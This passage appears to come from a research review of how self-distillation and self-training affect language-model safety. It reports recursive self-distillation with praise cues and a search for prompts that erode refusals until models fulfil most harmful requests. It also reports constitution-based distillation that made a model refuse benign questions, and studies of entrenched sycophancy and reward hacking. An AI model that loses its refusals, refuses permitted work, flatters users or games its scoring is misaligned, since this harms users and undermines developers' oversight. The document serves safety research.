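The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on one category of token at a time. Training only on tokens that signal a turn towards considering risk raised the share of safe responses from 54.4% to 89.3%, although fewer than one response in two contained such a token on average. Training on every token raised it to only 83.5%.

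But even function words and punctuation, which Liu and colleagues classify as irrelevant to safety, raised safe responses to 75.6%. Tang and Yen similarly found that ordinary words such as "How" carried part of a teacher's attitude to harm. Although a word list can identify where a refusal visibly begins, it can't fully separate a model's safety behaviour from its normal writing.

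## When a model's own outputs weaken its safety

ThinkSafe and OPSA both depend on a frozen copy of the original model, which either writes the refusals or scores them. A developer could instead use each updated model as the teacher for the next one. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* tested this with models that gave a safe answer to every request in the training set. In the worst runs, the models eventually complied with nearly every harmful request in a separate test.

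### Praise for refusing

The training set contained 20 harmful requests, such as how to hack into someone else's account. The main models were Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. Each model's teacher was the same model with a short cue added to its context, usually "Excellent" or "I like Owls". These cues did not make the original models more compliant.

One round of the procedure, called recursive self-distillation, has three steps:

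1. The current model answers one of the requests with the cue in its context.
2. A single weight update trains the model to give the same token probabilities without the cue.
3. The updated model becomes both teacher and student for the next request.

After 20 rounds the model has trained on every request once, and the loop starts again. The researchers call this version off-policy, because the cue influences the answers but the student never receives it. In their on-policy version, as in OPSA, the model answers without the cue, which only the teacher receives.

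With "Excellent" as the cue, 120 off-policy rounds raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that Qwen3 fulfilled from 31% to 97%, and 80 rounds raised Phi-4's share from 26% to 94%. On-policy training with the same cue did less damage, leaving the share between 47% and 57% after many more rounds. The models did not get worse at arithmetic or at following instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

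These figures show how bad the outcome can get. For each run, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest misalignment scores on a set of validation questions, after excluding models that produced too much broken text. The learning rate also varied between runs.

A more realistic version replaced the cue with comments from a simulated user, who accepted refusals and never pressed for an answer. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. But the user was told to give only positive feedback on the model's answers, so it also praised the model for complying once it began to do so.

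#### Harmless prompts

The researchers report that random harmless prompts did not cause the effect in early trials, and that they then searched for harmless prompts that would. For each candidate, they estimated how much one self-distillation update would raise the probability of harmful answers relative to safe ones, much as He and colleagues had done for ordinary fine-tuning. They trained on the prompts with the highest estimates and repeated the search as the model changed.

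The table shows SORRY-Bench compliance (%) after training on different mixtures with "Excellent" as the cue. The harmless prompts in the mixed sets were random.

| Training prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 31 | 26 | 26 |
| 75% harmful | 88 | 49 | 99 | 79 |
| 50% harmful | 84 | 48 | 94 | 98 |
| 25% harmful | 72 | 14 | 90 | 75 |
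| All harmless, selected | 83 | 53 | 70 | 70 |

Adding harmless prompts did not reliably protect either model. On-policy training damaged Phi-4 more with mixed prompts than with harmful prompts alone, perhaps because the training settings differed. The result for each mixture also comes from a single trained model.

Compliance is a broad measure, and some of these answers may have been mild. StrongREJECT rates how harmful an answer is, and Qwen3's score on it rose only from about 11% to 24% after off-policy training on selected harmless prompts.

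### Why the teacher has to move

The researchers ran two controls with the original model's safe answers. Ordinary SFT on a saved set of these answers made the models slightly less compliant, and distillation from a teacher frozen at its original weights did not raise compliance either. The failure therefore seems to occur only when the teacher changes along with the student.

Their explanation is that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, and that each round builds on the last. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 1% of the time, and the cue multiplies the odds of that opening by 1.5. If the teacher is frozen, a student that matches it perfectly stops at about 1.5%. If the student becomes the teacher after every round and the cue keeps the same effect, the probability reaches 10% after six rounds, 57% after 12 and 97%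 after 20.

The measurements partly fit this account. During training, Qwen3 moved steadily away from the original model, mostly in the first few tokens. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", left the models about as safe as before or safer, as expected if it favoured refusals. But the explanation also requires "Excellent" to favour compliance, and the original models complied no more often with that cue. The cue's initial effect may have been too small to detect, or may have changed direction during training. The researchers present the explanation only as a hypothesis.

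Larger Qwen3 models lost more safety. The 32-billion-parameter model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model became less compliant. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to cues, so self-distillation has more to amplify. The smaller models also had less safety to lose, because they complied more often to begin with.

#### A partial safeguard

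The researchers also ran the prompt search in reverse, training for 200 updates on the 20 harmless prompts with the lowest danger scores. Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. Phi-4's rise is hard to reconcile with the early finding that random harmless prompts were safe, since these were supposed to be the safest of all. Freezing the teacher worked better, but it ends the recursion that a developer might want for self-improvement.

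### A constitution in the teacher's prompt

Self-distillation can also make a model too cautious. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a constitution, a written set of safety principles. The student, Qwen3-VL-4B, is a model that answers questions about images. As in PolicyAlign, it wrote its own answers without the teacher's added text.

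The distilled model became safer, but judges found its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why animal welfare groups condemn them. The distilled model refused to help and gave a brief condemnation.

The team measured diversity by sampling 16 answers to each of 50 questions and checking how much the answers to the same question overlapped. Diversity and length both fell sharply, as short, formulaic replies replaced long explanations.

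#### A boundary instead of a target

In problems with checkable answers, the teacher's prompt often contains the solution. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which students learned shortcuts from such a teacher and sometimes referred to a solution missing from their own prompt. Wen and colleagues found no sign of this copying in their safety experiments, where the answers shared very few words with the teacher's added text. They attribute the problem to the teacher's answers, which the constitution made short and cautious, and say that training with reverse KL strengthened that tendency in the student.

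Their mathematical account treats a response as a point with two coordinates, $h$ for expressiveness and $s$ for how unsafe it is. A constitution sets a limit on $s$ but gives no ideal value of $h$. The resulting change in expressiveness is approximately

$$v_h \approx \frac{\rho\,k}{1-\rho^2}\max(0,\,s-s_{\text{limit}})$$

where $k$ is the strength of the safety pressure and $\rho$ is the coupling between the two directions. If $\rho$ is 0, safety training leaves expressiveness alone. If $\rho$ is −0.5, $k$ is 1 and the response exceeds the limit by 0.3, expressiveness falls at a rate of 0.2. For a problem with a known solution, the account instead gives $v_h \approx -c(h-h^*)$, which moves the response towards a target level $h^*$ from either side.

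The contrast depends heavily on the assumptions. Wen and colleagues did not measure $\rho$ in a real model, and they defined distance from the known solution in a way that makes the coupling cancel. Their results also complicate the contrast. When they gave the safety teacher a reference answer instead of a constitution, the helpfulness win rate fell further, to 14.4%, again without copying.

The evidence that the teacher lowered helpfulness is stronger. Removing the constitution from 15% of the safety prompts raised the helpfulness win rate only from 21.4% to 22.2%. Replacing the teacher as well raised it to 81.3%.

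#### Repairing the teacher first

The repair, COPSD, begins by training a better teacher with SFT. On general prompts, the teacher learns to keep giving the original model's answers when a constitution is in the prompt. On safety prompts, it learns from answers by much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The original model first rewrites these answers in its own style, and the team selects rewrites that match the model's usual response lengths. The second stage is on-policy distillation from the new teacher.

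The two win rates in the table are percentages, measured against the original model on BeaverTails-V. VLGuard is another safety test, and MathVista measures mathematical reasoning with images.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | VLGuard safety | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 74.8 |
| Self-distillation with a constitution | 64.5 | 25.0 | 91.7 | 71.1 |
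| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 57.3 |
| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 72.7 |

COPSD restored helpfulness and kept responses longer and more varied during training, but it lost some of the safety gain on VLGuard. Its win rates may be inflated, because GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-235B supplied answers for the training data and also judged the results.

Leaving the model's own answers out of the teacher's training lowered the student's MathVista score to 64.6, while safety stayed similar. Extending the teacher's SFT from two epochs to five lowered the student's safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%.

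In one published example, the COPSD model's answer also looks worse than the original model's, although Wen and colleagues present it as better. A user asked whether an object in an image, a red anarchy symbol, could promote drug abuse. The original model identified the symbol and said no. The COPSD model called it a sticker or label, could not rule out that it was a drug, and gave the number for Poison Control.

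### Limits of a model's own text

A developer can't collect refusals from a model that never refuses. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same point about reinforcement learning, which can make success more common only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. If a model refuses harmful requests once in 1,000 attempts, sampling five responses to each of 10,000 such requests would produce a refusal for only about 50 of them.

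A model's existing faults also enter the training data it generates. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 test models. They then tried seven ways of making a model's answers more consistent, most of which trained the model on its own answers. One fault was sycophancy, in which models that had learned to confirm correct calculations also confirmed wrong ones, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

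Each method reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. But self-training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that self-training strengthens faults that appear consistently across a model's answers and weakens those that appear only erratically.

Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes faults more common if faulty answers tend to score higher. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always outscore the honest ones, the highest-scoring of three is sycophantic 66% of the time. If they always score lower, this falls to 3%. One method they tested scores each answer by the model's own average log-probability per token, which favours the model's most confident answers.

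A safety classifier can let faults through in a similar way. If 40% of a model's answers are unsafe, and a classifier accepts 95% of the safe answers and 10% of the unsafe ones, about 6.6% of the accepted answers are unsafe. These are the kind the classifier fails to detect, so if training makes them more common, the same classifier will miss more of them in the next round. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, therefore treats alignment in models that retrain on their own filtered outputs as a recursive process.

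Saved answers also become off-policy as the model changes. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own samples, gradually lowering the learning rate kept instruction following from declining indefinitely but did not reverse the decline.

### Whether the failures contradict the earlier findings

Fraser and colleagues found that self-generated answers preserved more safety than a dataset's original answers, and ThinkSafe used self-generated answers to add safety. Both studies drew the answers from a fixed version of the model. Similarly, in the controls of the recursive experiments, training on a fixed set of safe answers did no harm. Training on fresh answers can also be safe. OPSA used them throughout training, but with a frozen teacher and an explicit instruction to refuse. The results conflict only with the broader claim that a model stays safe as long as it trains on its own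 fresh text.

Filtering may explain another part of the difference. Unlike ThinkSafe, the recursive procedure had no safety filter, so the model trained on any harmful answers it wrote. A filter would have caught many of those answers. It might not have stopped the drift from starting, because the first answers were all safe while the probabilities behind them were already changing. The researchers did not test the effect of a filter.

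The subject of the training data does not reliably predict its effect on safety. Training on refusals of harmful requests made models safer in ThinkSafe but less safe under recursive self-distillation with praise. With the same 20 requests, the effect also depended on whether the cue was "Excellent" or an instruction not to help.

Developers are most likely to use many rounds of self-training when they want to make a model more capable, but there is less evidence about this case. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety fell in every model tested after training on self-generated data, and that the decline grew as self-training continued. One agent that had avoided phishing websites no longer avoided them at all. But training on tasks often weakens safety no matter who writes the answers, so comparing models before and after self-training can't show how much of the loss came from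 using their own text.
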